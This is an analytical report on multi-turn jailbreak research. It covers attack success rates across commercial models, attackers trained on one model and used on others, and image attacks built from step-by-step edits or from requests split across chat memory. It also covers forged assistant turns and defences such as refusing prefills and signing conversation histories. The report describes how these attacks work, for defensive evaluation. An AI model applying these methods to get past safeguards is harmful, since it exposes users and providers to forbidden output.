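Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.8 points, from 88.3% to 43.5%, but lowered the single-prompt rate by only about 10 points. This is the study's best-controlled comparison, because the model and the testing software stayed the same.

This result comes from one model, so it doesn't establish that reasoning protects models in general. Even with reasoning on, Grok had a higher multi-turn rate than every other company's model except Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can turn reasoning on or off in their products, and their users may never know which setting they chose. A report that an attack works on "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting.

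#### Strategies and subjects

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a request into pieces, and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

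The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the choice of strategy. The range across models somewhat exaggerates this difference, because a single extreme model can produce a wide range, and Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five strategies. Still, ten of the 15 models had overall rates below 25%, and two had rates above 70%.

These results are evidence that the same strategies work on different companies' models, though with very different success rates. Because the attacker could adapt to each model, the results don't show that any particular conversation would work on more than one.

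Success rates also varied widely with the subject of the request. Attacks about murder succeeded in 46 of 75 attempts, while attacks about bomb threats succeeded in 2 of 54. Most subjects had only about five attacks per model, too few to compare models on a single subject. The collection also mixes serious requests with much milder ones. Attacks in the "branded content" category succeeded 48% of the time, and profanity was among the most successful subjects for single prompts. A high overall success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model often gives dangerous instructions.

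#### How reliable the figures are

The study tested models without a product's system prompt and filters, so its results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro don't cover ChatGPT or the Gemini app. The results also date from May 2026, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent attacks, the usual 95% margin is

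±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Conley and Chang use this formula with *n* as the number of attacks. But the 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the attacks were evenly divided among the models, each model faced about 466 of them in 97 conversations. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is then probably between 2.9 percentage points, which assumes every attack was independent, and 6.3 points, which assumes all the attacks in a conversation always had the same outcome.

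With the wider margins, the difference between Nova 2 Lite (7.9%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%) could be due to chance, so the order of the eight most resistant models is uncertain. GPT-5.4 would still be clearly more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.5. No plausible correction would change the positions of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok, because their results are so much higher.

The success rates are shares of attacks, which can differ from the share of conversations that contained a successful attack. On Claude Opus 4.5, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success could range from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. A company worried about determined attackers would want to know where in that range the share falls.

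The success labels are also hard to assess. Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's existing testing process and didn't check them again. They don't report how often the labels agree with human raters, or whether the agreement varies between models. The team that built the collection also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the figures describe a difficult test rather than typical use.

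Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells AI Defense, a product that protects AI applications from outside the model. In its summary, Cisco argues that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". That may be good advice, but the study supports it only indirectly, because the researchers never measured how many of the attacks an outside filter would have stopped.

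One proposal is for companies to publish success rates for each attack strategy, which would be useful given how much models differ. Another is for them to review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn success rates are more than 15 percentage points apart. This rule would flag GPT-5.4, but also Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models tested.

A third proposal would hold back a new release if the success rate for any of the three most effective prompt types, or any of the three weakest subjects, rose by more than 3 percentage points. Conley and Chang chose that threshold because the largest margin of error for any model's single-prompt rate was 2.1 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts combined. For a type with 100 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin would be about 9 points, so chance variation could often delay a release.

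### A medical test over four turns

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested two commercial models turn by turn. The conversations started from 466 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound. GPT-4o mini then played a patient who kept pressing for harmful information over three more turns, using tactics such as urgency and claims of authority. GPT-4o mini also scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Neither tested model had a system prompt.

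| Unsafe answers | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at the first turn could easily be due to chance, but by the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe answers 19 times as often as Claude. Persistence seems to have made Claude more cautious. Its replies pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of cases at the first turn and 38.8% at the fourth.

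Each percentage counts only the answers given at that turn, so Claude's 4.1% at the end doesn't mean that 96% of the conversations were safe throughout. Claude had already answered nearly a third of the questions unsafely before the patient applied any pressure, and a real patient could have acted on those answers.

The 19-fold gap also depends on a fairly weak attacker, GPT-4o mini. Just over half of its second-turn messages only restated the request. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the patient instead, the tested Claude model's rate of unsafe answers at the second turn rose from 28.3% to 49.4%.

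The later turns of that experiment are unusable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write its part, and the software passed these refusals on as if the patient had written them. By the fourth turn, this happened in 53.9% of conversations. GPT-4.1 mini was not tested against the stronger attacker, so the size of the gap with that attacker is unknown.

On GPT-4.1 mini, much of the increase in unsafe answers didn't require an adaptive attacker. A fixed script of follow-up messages raised the rate from 34.5% to 58.6% by the fourth turn. Rewording the script in response to the model's replies gave almost the same result, 59.7%. Letting the attacker choose its tactics freely raised the rate to 78.8%, so for this model the choice of tactics mattered more than the rewording.

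Some of the unsafe answers came before the patient applied any pressure, so they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. In the misdiagnosis category, 69.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers were unsafe at the first turn, when the patient had only asked an ordinary question. Pressure had a clearer effect on health misinformation, where the rate of unsafe answers rose from 15.0% to 83.8%.

Sheoran and Hao also tested a defence in which a classifier added a warning to messages it classified as risky before they reached GPT-4.1 mini. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%. The classifier also wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. Sheoran and Hao use this figure to estimate how often it would flag safe patient questions, but the prompts come from a collection of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary questions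 could be lower.

In Cisco's test, 13.0% of multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, compared with at most 3.6% of single-prompt attacks on any Claude model. In the medical test, however, Sonnet 4.5 became safer with each turn. Whether a model gets worse over a conversation therefore depends on the requests and the attacker as well as the model.

### Replaying conversations on another company's model

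*ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation that works on one model also works on another, which neither of these studies did. Its automated attack, also called ICON, leads up to a forbidden request over three turns and revises its messages if the model refuses. The researchers sent the messages that had succeeded on one model, unchanged, to other models.

Of the conversations that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95.9% also worked on GPT-4o, and 92.3% worked on Llama 4. Transfer from GPT-4o to Alibaba's Qwen-Max was lower, at 67.9%. The first figure is direct evidence that attacks using fixed user messages can transfer from one company's closed model to another's.

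However, GPT-4o was an easy target in this study. Lin and colleagues compared ICON with eight other multi-turn attacks, and all nine succeeded on at least 73% of requests to GPT-4o, so a high transfer rate to that model is less informative. The threshold for success was also low, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-4o as the judge.

ICON succeeded on all 200 requests when it could revise its messages for Qwen-Max, but about a third of the conversations from GPT-4o failed when replayed on Qwen-Max unchanged. Lin and colleagues suggest that filtering specific to Qwen-Max blocked some of them. If so, the filtering did not stop an attacker who could revise the messages and try again.

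ICON's results also conflict with Cisco's. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ICON succeeded on 97.0% of requests and Crescendo, the gradual escalation attack, succeeded on 92.5%, while Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 13.0% of the time. Cisco found Gemini 3 Pro more than five times as vulnerable as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Crescendo did slightly better on Claude than on Gemini in Lin and colleagues' tests.

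The studies used different requests, judges and settings, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to any single cause with certainty. Retries probably explain part of it. On Gemini 3 Pro, ICON's first attempt succeeded on 50.0% of requests, and revisions raised the total to 92.5%. A low success rate in Cisco's test therefore doesn't show that an attacker who keeps trying would fail.

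### Attackers trained on one model and tested on others

Other studies tested whether attackers trained against one model also work on others. The attacker converses with a target model, a judge scores the target's replies, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, trained a separate attacker against each of four open models, then tested every attacker on all four. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

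| Attacker trained against | On Llama 3.1 8B | On Gemma 2 9B | On Qwen2.5 7B | On Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 80.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 83.8% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 75.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% | 48.0% | 86.3% | 93.8% |

Llama and Gemma were the hardest models to attack. Across three collections of requests, attackers trained against them averaged success rates of 82.2% and 84.6% on the other models, compared with 72.9% and 55.9% for attackers trained against Qwen and Mistral. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on a more robust model produces a more general attacker.

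Those averages exaggerate the advantage. Each one leaves out the model that the attacker trained against, so an attacker trained against a hard model is tested on an easier set of models. Comparing the attackers on the same model is fairer. On Llama, the attacker trained against Gemma succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the one trained against Mistral. On Mistral, all four attackers succeeded at least 88% of the time, and the one trained against Llama did worst. Training against a hard model helped substantially on another hard model, but not reliably on an easy one.

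#### Why a harder target can produce a better attacker

If a model complies with blunt requests as readily as with subtle ones, both earn high scores, so the attacker has little incentive to become subtle. A model that is harder to jailbreak refuses the blunt requests, so the attacker has to learn approaches that get past stronger refusal training. Those approaches will often work on weaker models too.

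Suppose that 90 out of 100 approaches work on an easy model, and that 30 of those 90 and none of the other 10 work on a hard one. Every working approach an attacker finds on the hard model will also work on the easy one, but only a third of those it could find on the easy model will work on the hard one.

Some of this asymmetry would arise even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, because nearly every attack works on the easy model. Success against an easy model is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has learned something general, much weaker than success against a different hard model.

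In *MJ*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against Llama 3.1 8B that transferred poorly to gpt-oss-20b, a more resistant open model from OpenAI. They counted only whether the final reply of a single attempt was harmful. The attacker succeeded on 70% to 73% of requests to Llama, depending on the collection of requests, but on only 1% to 4% of requests to gpt-oss-20b.

Attackers trained against gpt-oss-20b itself averaged between 95.8% and 98.7% success on the four easier models. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier, much lower ones, because the measure now counted a harmful reply at any of five turns in any of three attempts. By the same measure, the attackers trained against Llama had already averaged 97.9% and 98.3% on those four models, which include Llama. Training on the harder model therefore produced no consistent gain on the easier ones, where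 there was almost no room for improvement.

The attackers also often needed very little conversation. When one of the Llama-trained attackers succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B, the first harmful reply came at turn 1.26 on average. Since no attack can succeed before turn 1, at least 74% of these successful attacks must have worked with the first message. They count as multi-turn jailbreaks in the results, even though they needed only one turn.

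#### Results on commercial models

All the models that Xiong and colleagues attacked were open, as were those in Park and colleagues' main experiments, including gpt-oss-20b.

He and colleagues tested commercial models with TRACE, the attacker they developed alongside their study of which turns matter. They first found that an attacker trained against one model could be much less effective on others. A version trained on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 90.9% of the time on that model but averaged 42.1% on two others. A version trained on gpt-oss-20b, a hard target, averaged 72.0% on the models it hadn't trained on. But it reached only 56.0% on Llama 3.1 8B with the HarmBench requests, compared with 79.7% for the attacker trained on Llama itself.

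An attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B together succeeded 89.6% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, which it hadn't encountered in training. With five attempts per HarmBench request, it succeeded at least once on 96.7% of requests to GPT-4o and 93.1% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, both commercial models.

The success rate for a single attempt must be lower than the rate over five, but it can't be very low. If every request had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, 93.1% over five attempts would imply 41% for one, and the equivalent figure on GPT-4o would be 49%. If some requests are harder than others, the average for a single attempt must be higher than these figures. The scoring may also have been lenient. On open models, this attacker's average success rate was 86.0% with Llama Guard 4, the judge used in the commercial tests, and 77.7% with GPT-4o as judge.

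This is good evidence that an attacker trained only on open models can succeed on commercial ones from two companies. But the attacker adapts to each reply, so the result doesn't show that the same conversation worked on both models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also older than GPT-5.4 and the Claude models in Cisco's test, so the attacker's success on them is a poor guide to how well it would work on the newer ones.

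## Whether the attacks carry over to image generation in chat

Many chat products also make pictures, and these, like text answers, can depend on earlier messages. Someone who asks for a harbour at dawn and then writes "make it stormy" expects a stormy harbour, although the second message doesn't mention a harbour. An attacker could use this dependence to build up a forbidden picture over several turns.

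### How an image system uses earlier turns

When a chat model calls a separate image generator, it can reword the request to include the harbour from earlier in the chat, perhaps as "a harbour at dawn in a storm". OpenAI tells developers that its chat models automatically reword image requests.

The system can also edit its previous picture. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines editing as producing a new image from a source image and a text instruction. In a sequence of edits, each instruction depends on the result of the one before. The earlier words then matter less, because the harbour is already in the picture.

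Developers can choose whether to have this continuity. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends one interface for making a picture from a single prompt and another for conversational editing.

Image systems sometimes fail to follow an instruction partway through a chat, and an attack that needs every step will fail when that happens. *Edit-R2* (2026), a study of editing over several turns, gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 failed to add an object at the second turn and Google's Nano-Banana-2 did not follow instructions at the second and third.

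### Where a safety check can sit

A provider can check the user's message, the rewritten prompt (along with any picture the user wants to edit) or the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes checks at all three points. A language model first screens the request. A second model then inspects all the text and images going into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

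OpenAI tested the full system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of its two image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen.

When OpenAI (2025) introduced image generation in GPT-4o, it replayed thousands of adversarial conversations written by outside testers. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%.

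A forbidden picture can get past some of these checks. Suppose a provider bans pictures of dogs in hats. A user asks for a dog on a bench, then asks the system to add a hat. Neither message breaks the rule, so a filter that reads one message at a time passes both. The rewritten prompt mentions a dog in a hat and the finished picture shows one, so a check on either could catch it. Real attacks can be harder to catch because the messages may describe the forbidden element indirectly, and the rewritten prompt may then do the same.

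### Chain-of-Jailbreak

In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested step-by-step editing on four services that newer models have since replaced. They ran the tests by hand on the companies' own websites with default settings, so their results apply to the finished products.

Annotators wrote 150 harmful requests that all four services refused. A language model turned these into 1,070 sequences, most of them with two messages. The opening message asked for an acceptable picture, and the next one added, removed or changed something. The researchers also took 50 of the original requests and compared the attack with five single-prompt jailbreaks, such as role-play and emotional appeals. Human annotators judged the results:

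| Service | Editing: share of all sequences | Editing: share of the 50 requests | Best single-prompt method: share of the 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% | 8% |

The last two columns exaggerate the benefit of editing. Each request had about seven editing sequences on average and apparently counted as a success if any of them worked, whereas each single-prompt method had one wording. The share of all sequences that worked is a fairer comparison, and it is still more than three times the single prompts' success rate on every service.

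Those single prompts were also a weak baseline. SneakyPrompt, an automated attack that searches for substitute words, succeeded 57% of the time, close to Chain-of-Jailbreak's 62.3% on GPT-4o, but it needed about 25 queries, compared with two for the editing attack. The comparison is loose because SneakyPrompt's figure may come from earlier tests on DALL·E 2, an older image generator. Editing may therefore mainly save the attacker effort, rather than produce pictures that other attacks can't.

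Only 19.3% of the sequences in the test produced purely pictorial content. The rest put harmful slogans or other text into an image, so the overall success rates are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get, for example, a violent scene. When the edits changed pictorial elements, success ranged from 72% on GPT-4o to 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

#### Asking the model to think twice

Wang and colleagues blame safeguards that focus on the user's current message and neglect the rest of the conversation and the resulting picture. Their defence, Think-Twice Prompting, tells the model to describe the picture it is about to make and decide whether the picture is safe.

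The researchers tested the defense on 40 attack sequences that had succeeded against all four services. Asking the model only to describe the picture it would produce stopped 55% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 but none on GPT-4o. Asking only for a safety decision stopped 90% to 98%, depending on the service, and asking for both stopped 93% to 100%. Having the model predict the picture was evidently not enough without also reminding it to judge whether the picture was safe.

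The defence probably looks better in this test than it would in use. Some of the 40 attacks might have failed on a second try anyway, and the attackers didn't adapt to the new instruction. The reported tests also leave out harmless requests, so the rate of wrongful refusals is unknown, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests it could be considerable. The researchers added the instruction to the user's message because they couldn't edit the services' system prompts. A provider would have to put it somewhere the attacker couldn't remove it.

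### Splitting a request across the system's memory

*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how image systems combine earlier messages. It distinguishes three kinds of memory, in which a system keeps the whole conversation, keeps a running summary, or retrieves only the earlier messages that seem most relevant. This memory lasts for one chat, unlike an assistant's long-term memory.

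Their attack, Inception, divides the description of a forbidden picture into parts and sends them as successive messages. If the system rejects a part, the program rewords it and divides it further. The researchers explain the idea with a simple model. If a description has a total harmfulness *M*, and a filter blocks any message that scores above ω, then *N* equal parts will all pass when

*M* / *N* < ω, or equivalently *N* > *M* / ω.

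If a description's total harmfulness is 10 and the filter's limit is 3, four parts scoring 2.5 each would pass. In this model, harmfulness divides evenly and the filter never adds the parts together. The researchers acknowledge that real descriptions don't divide evenly, and some attacks failed because one part remained too explicit.

#### From a simulation to commercial products

The researchers developed the attack on VisionFlow, a system they built from an open image generator (Stable Diffusion 3.5), the three kinds of memory and a choice of filters. With OpenAI's text and image filters switched on, Inception succeeded on 32.3% of attempts with a collection of 100 harmful descriptions, compared with 12.3% for SneakyPrompt. On a second collection of 30 descriptions, Inception succeeded on 28.7% of attempts.

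They then sent the messages they had generated on VisionFlow to three commercial products. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each picture was unsafe, after a preliminary comparison with human ratings. The table also includes Chain of Attack, a multi-turn jailbreak that the researchers adapted from text chat:

| Product and image generator, as the study lists them | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Chain of Attack |
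|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 and DALL·E 3 | 48.0% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Imagen | 52.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Grok 3 with Aurora | 56.7% | 27.3% | 17.7% |

The researchers replayed the attack on products from three companies, and it worked without a new search on each, which is fairly strong evidence of transfer. The success rates were higher than on VisionFlow, which is odd because the researchers had fitted the attack to VisionFlow. The commercial systems may have been better at combining the messages, or their filters may have been weaker. The researchers may also have sent only messages that had already succeeded, which would raise the rates by selection.

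It is also unclear which image generator ChatGPT used. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so some pictures attributed to DALL·E 3 may have come from its successor.

#### Checks on the memory and the picture

On VisionFlow, Inception succeeded an average of 45.3% of the time against filters that checked only text, 34.6% against filters that checked only the picture, and 33.6% against combinations of the two. Checking the picture seems more useful because the harmful parts finally appear together in the picture. But these tests apparently used the collection of 30 descriptions, so small differences between filters mean little.

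Zhao and colleagues also tried a memory scanner, which checks the combined conversation before the generator receives it, and a caption check, which describes the finished picture in words and applies a text filter to the description. The success rates were:

| Checks in use | 100 descriptions | 30 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus the memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
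| The same, plus the caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Text filter and caption check, without the image filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |

The memory scanner's small effect is surprising. If the attack worked only because the filter read one message at a time, reading all the messages together should have stopped most attempts. The researchers suggest that the reworded parts don't recreate the forbidden term when the system combines them. A text filter then finds an indirect description, while the image generator can still draw what it describes.

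In another experiment that supports this, a language model reworded each whole description as a single message. This attack succeeded 16.7% of the time on the 30 descriptions, compared with 28.7% for the full attack. Rewording alone achieved more than half of the full attack's success rate, so the conversation accounted for at most the remaining 12 percentage points. A cleaner test would send the final parts of each successful attack together in one message.

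A detector for disjointed text did badly, because ordinary users also build up pictures in fragments and it flagged many of them.

### The same picture by one request or several edits

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison of single requests and conversations in *UniSAFE*. They turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into several versions, including a single text request, a single edit to an existing picture, and a four-turn sequence that created a picture and then edited it three times. Three AI judges scored the results, and their average ratings closely matched human ratings.

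| Model | One text request | One edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

Four-turn attacks succeeded more often than single text requests on both models, by 4.9 points on GPT-5 and 9.9 on Gemini. More than half of each increase appeared with a single image edit. The remaining 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Starting from a picture may matter as much as having a conversation.

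All eight open models that could do both tasks showed the opposite pattern. On OmniGen2, for example, success fell from 55.8% with one text request to 17.4% over four turns. Lee and colleagues note that such models generate pictures whether or not the request is safe. Splitting the request therefore avoids no refusals, and each extra edit is another chance for the model to make a mistake. Multi-turn editing seems to help an attacker only when a system has safeguards to get around and edits well enough to keep the result intact.

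### Why chat-style framing carries over poorly

Many text jailbreaks surround a request with a story, a role or an innocent purpose, and gradual escalation often builds that context over several turns. Zhao and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't suit image generators, for two reasons.

They say an image generator has no persona, so an attacker can't persuade it to play a different character or relax its rules. It also draws on the whole prompt. If the attacker adds a long story about a history lesson, the classroom, teacher and pupils may all appear in the picture and crowd out what the attacker wanted, whereas a chat model can read the story and still answer the specific question at the end.

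Chain of Attack's low success rates fit this argument. Its images also matched the intended descriptions less closely than Inception's did, averaging 0.179 on ChatGPT, compared with 0.332, on the CLIP score, a standard measure of how closely an image fits a text. But Chain of Attack also did poorly on GPT-5 in *MT-JailBench*'s stricter comparison of text attacks, so a stronger attack, such as Crescendo, would have been a better test.

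The claim about persona applies to the image generator but may not apply to the whole product. A chat model with its own persona and refusals may sit in front of the generator, and an attacker might persuade it to pass on a request it would otherwise decline. The chat model could also drop the surrounding story when it rewrites the prompt, which would reduce the distortion. In GPT-4o, OpenAI built image generation into the chat model itself, so the distinction between a chat model that can be persuaded and an image generator that can't is less clear. But persuasion is of little use against a filter outside the model, and Lee and colleagues found that every refusal of an image request by GPT-5 or Gemini came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request without any explanation from the model.

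Another possible route is to insert invented assistant messages into the chat history. In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) did this with a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that could generate images. They argue that the weakness affects nearly all commercial chat APIs, because models learn to distrust users' messages but not their own earlier ones. The paper includes a few harmful pictures, which show that the attack can work on an image system, but it gives no success rates and has "Work in progress" in place of a conclusion. It also covers only this one model, so it provides no evidence about other companies' systems.

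Image generation in chat clearly builds on earlier messages, as text chat does, and a filter that reads only the latest message will miss that context. Role-play and scene-setting carry over less well. Providers also have an advantage with images, because a harmful picture has to be complete at some point and a filter can inspect it then, whereas a harmful text answer may be spread over several replies.

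### Current GPT and Gemini image systems

OpenAI has replaced its image models several times since these attacks appeared, most recently with the family covered in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. No independent test of multi-turn attacks on GPT-Image-2.6 or Google's latest image model appears to have been published, so we don't know whether the attacks carry over to them. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and did not report separate results for conversations.

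Other tests from 2026 cover fairly recent systems but different attacks. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, by putting instructions inside the picture the user asks the model to edit. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026) divided the harmful intent between several input images and tested GPT Image 2, among other models. This attack resembles Inception in that no single part reveals the aim, but the parts can all arrive in one request, so its success wouldn't show that earlier turns matter.

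*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested whether four editing systems consider the picture and the instruction together when deciding what to allow, and found that they often judge the two inconsistently. This could help an attacker who edits step by step, because the existing picture may be harmful even if the new instruction is not. But the study recorded only whether a system accepted a request, not whether the resulting picture was harmful.

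A case reported in the news comes closer to a conversational attack. In June 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, said that a small change to a popular, harmless-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures. According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* attributes the problem partly to the chatbot's contextual memory. Neither report gives a success rate or a comparison with a fresh chat, which would be the simplest way to test whether memory played a part.

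## Defences built into the interface

A provider can make a chat interface harder to exploit without retraining the model. It can protect the conversation record so that clients can't pass off their own words as the model's, or it can check the conversation for harmful content, whoever wrote it.

Whether protecting the record helps depends partly on who the attacker is. If a protection is optional for developers, it may stop someone attacking a website's chatbot, but an attacker with an API key will leave it off.

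### Refusing a prefill

To refuse prefills, the provider's server checks the role of the last message in each request. If that message is from the assistant, the server returns an error and the model never runs. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to Claude's written reasoning, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject every prefill, while earlier models reject prefills only when reasoning is on.

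The change reached Anthropic's smallest model in October 2026 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, still accepted them. Anthropic is also retiring older models and has scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

Refusing prefills fully blocks an attack that relies only on a prefill. The models in Brůna and colleagues' test refused nearly every plain request, so without the prefill, an attacker would have to find another way to deliver the text. But the server doesn't examine earlier messages, so this check can't detect a false turn that is already complete.

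The server also rejects harmless prefills. For developers who used prefills to set the format of a reply, Anthropic suggests structured outputs, which make the reply follow a format the developer specifies, or instructions in the system prompt. To resume a reply that was cut off, developers now have to ask for the rest in a new user message.

Software that puts an assistant message last by accident will fail too. *Bug*, a report on a Google developer forum, describes Claude sessions in Google's Antigravity coding tool that ran normally for several turns and then stopped with the prefill error. The sessions had used 130 credits and returned nothing useful. The user who posted the report suspected that Antigravity had assembled the message history wrongly. The report shows that such failures can affect people who have never heard of prefills, though one complaint isn't enough to tell how common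 they are.

### Keeping the conversation on the provider's servers

When the server stores the conversation, the client sends only its new message and an identifier, and the server retrieves the earlier messages before running the model. The client never sends back the assistant's messages, so it can't alter them on the way.

Providers mostly offer this for speed and convenience. Anthropic introduced its version, message threads, in beta on 2 November 2026 to make requests smaller and replies start sooner. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. OpenAI designed its conversation objects to last across sessions and devices, and its 30-day limit on stored responses doesn't apply to them. Google recommends its newer interface, which stores conversations by default, for all new projects, and says in *Interactions API* that it will launch all new models there.

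All three companies let the developer choose whether conversations are held on the company's servers, so an attacker with an API key can still write a false history. Developers can use server-held conversations to protect a product from its visitors, though. The chatbot plugins that let visitors forge replies in Kaya and colleagues' study could have prevented this by keeping the history either with the AI provider or in a database on the plugin's own servers.

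Even if the developer imported no messages from elsewhere, the stored record may contain only part of what the model reads. Google stores the inputs and outputs, but the client sends the system instructions and the list of tools with each request. The instructions can therefore change halfway through a conversation without any change to the message history.

Microsoft warns that keeping every user's chats could be expensive. Some customers may also object on privacy grounds to another company storing medical or legal conversations, even for a day. They can switch storage off, but then they lose the protection. Developers also lose some control, because an application that trims or summarises old messages has to use the provider's editing tools.

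### Signing the record

A provider can instead leave the record with the client and make any change to it detectable. Microsoft proposes that providers sign conversation histories with a secret key and check the signature on later requests. One way to do this uses a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can calculate. After message *i*, the server computes

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*, *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ᵢ),

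where *K* is the key and *m*₁ to *m*ᵢ are the messages so far, with their roles. The server sends the tag to the client along with the reply. When the client returns the messages and the tag, the server repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the result differs.

In the knock-knock joke from the start of this report, suppose the client changes the assistant's "Who's there?" to "Come in." The old tag no longer matches, and the client can't calculate a new one without the key. If the tag has 256 bits, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The server only has to store the key, so Microsoft considers signatures more scalable than storing everyone's chats.

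A tag protects only what goes into its calculation. If that is the messages alone, a user could take a genuine conversation with a provider's weaker model and continue it with a stronger one. Hao and colleagues' attack also used histories from a weaker model, but that model came from another company, so its replies would have no valid tag. Including the model's name and the account in the calculation would close this gap but also prevent developers from switching models during a conversation.

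A valid tag also does not prove that the record is complete. If a conversation is cut off after its second reply, the tag from that point is still valid. The automated version of Crescendo, which deletes refused questions and tries again from the previous turn, would therefore pass this check. To prevent this, the server would have to store the latest tag for each conversation, and users could no longer edit their last message and retry.

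Many legitimate changes would fail the check. A developer could resume an unaltered chat from a database, but couldn't import a chat from another company's model, add invented examples or replace old messages with a summary. A provider could allow these uses by accepting unsigned messages and marking them as unverified. The model would then not have to recognise inserted text by its style, which Wang and colleagues found models do unreliably. It would still need training to treat marked text with caution.

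Signatures offer little protection for open models, since anyone who runs the model can remove the check. Microsoft suggests changing the model itself so that it rejects a history with an invalid signature. I doubt this would last, because someone with the weights could probably train the behaviour away.

### Anthropic's check on reasoning blocks

The closest thing to a signed record in Anthropic's API is a check on Claude's reasoning. Claude may reason in writing before it answers. The API returns this reasoning as a thinking block, which contains an encrypted copy of the full text, called a signature, and a readable summary if the developer wants one. In a longer conversation, the client sends the blocks back so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic uses the signatures to verify that Claude produced them.

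*Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page, explains that with newer models the API also compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those that originally produced a block of reasoning. If they don't match, the API returns an error. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

Suppose a conversation contains two questions, each followed by reasoning and an answer, and the client is about to add a third question. The check would give these results:

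| What the client does | First reasoning block | Second reasoning block |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the system prompt or tools | Fails | Fails |
| Changes the first question | Fails | Fails |
| Changes the first answer | Passes | Fails |
| Changes the second question | Passes | Fails |
| Adds the third question | Passes | Passes |

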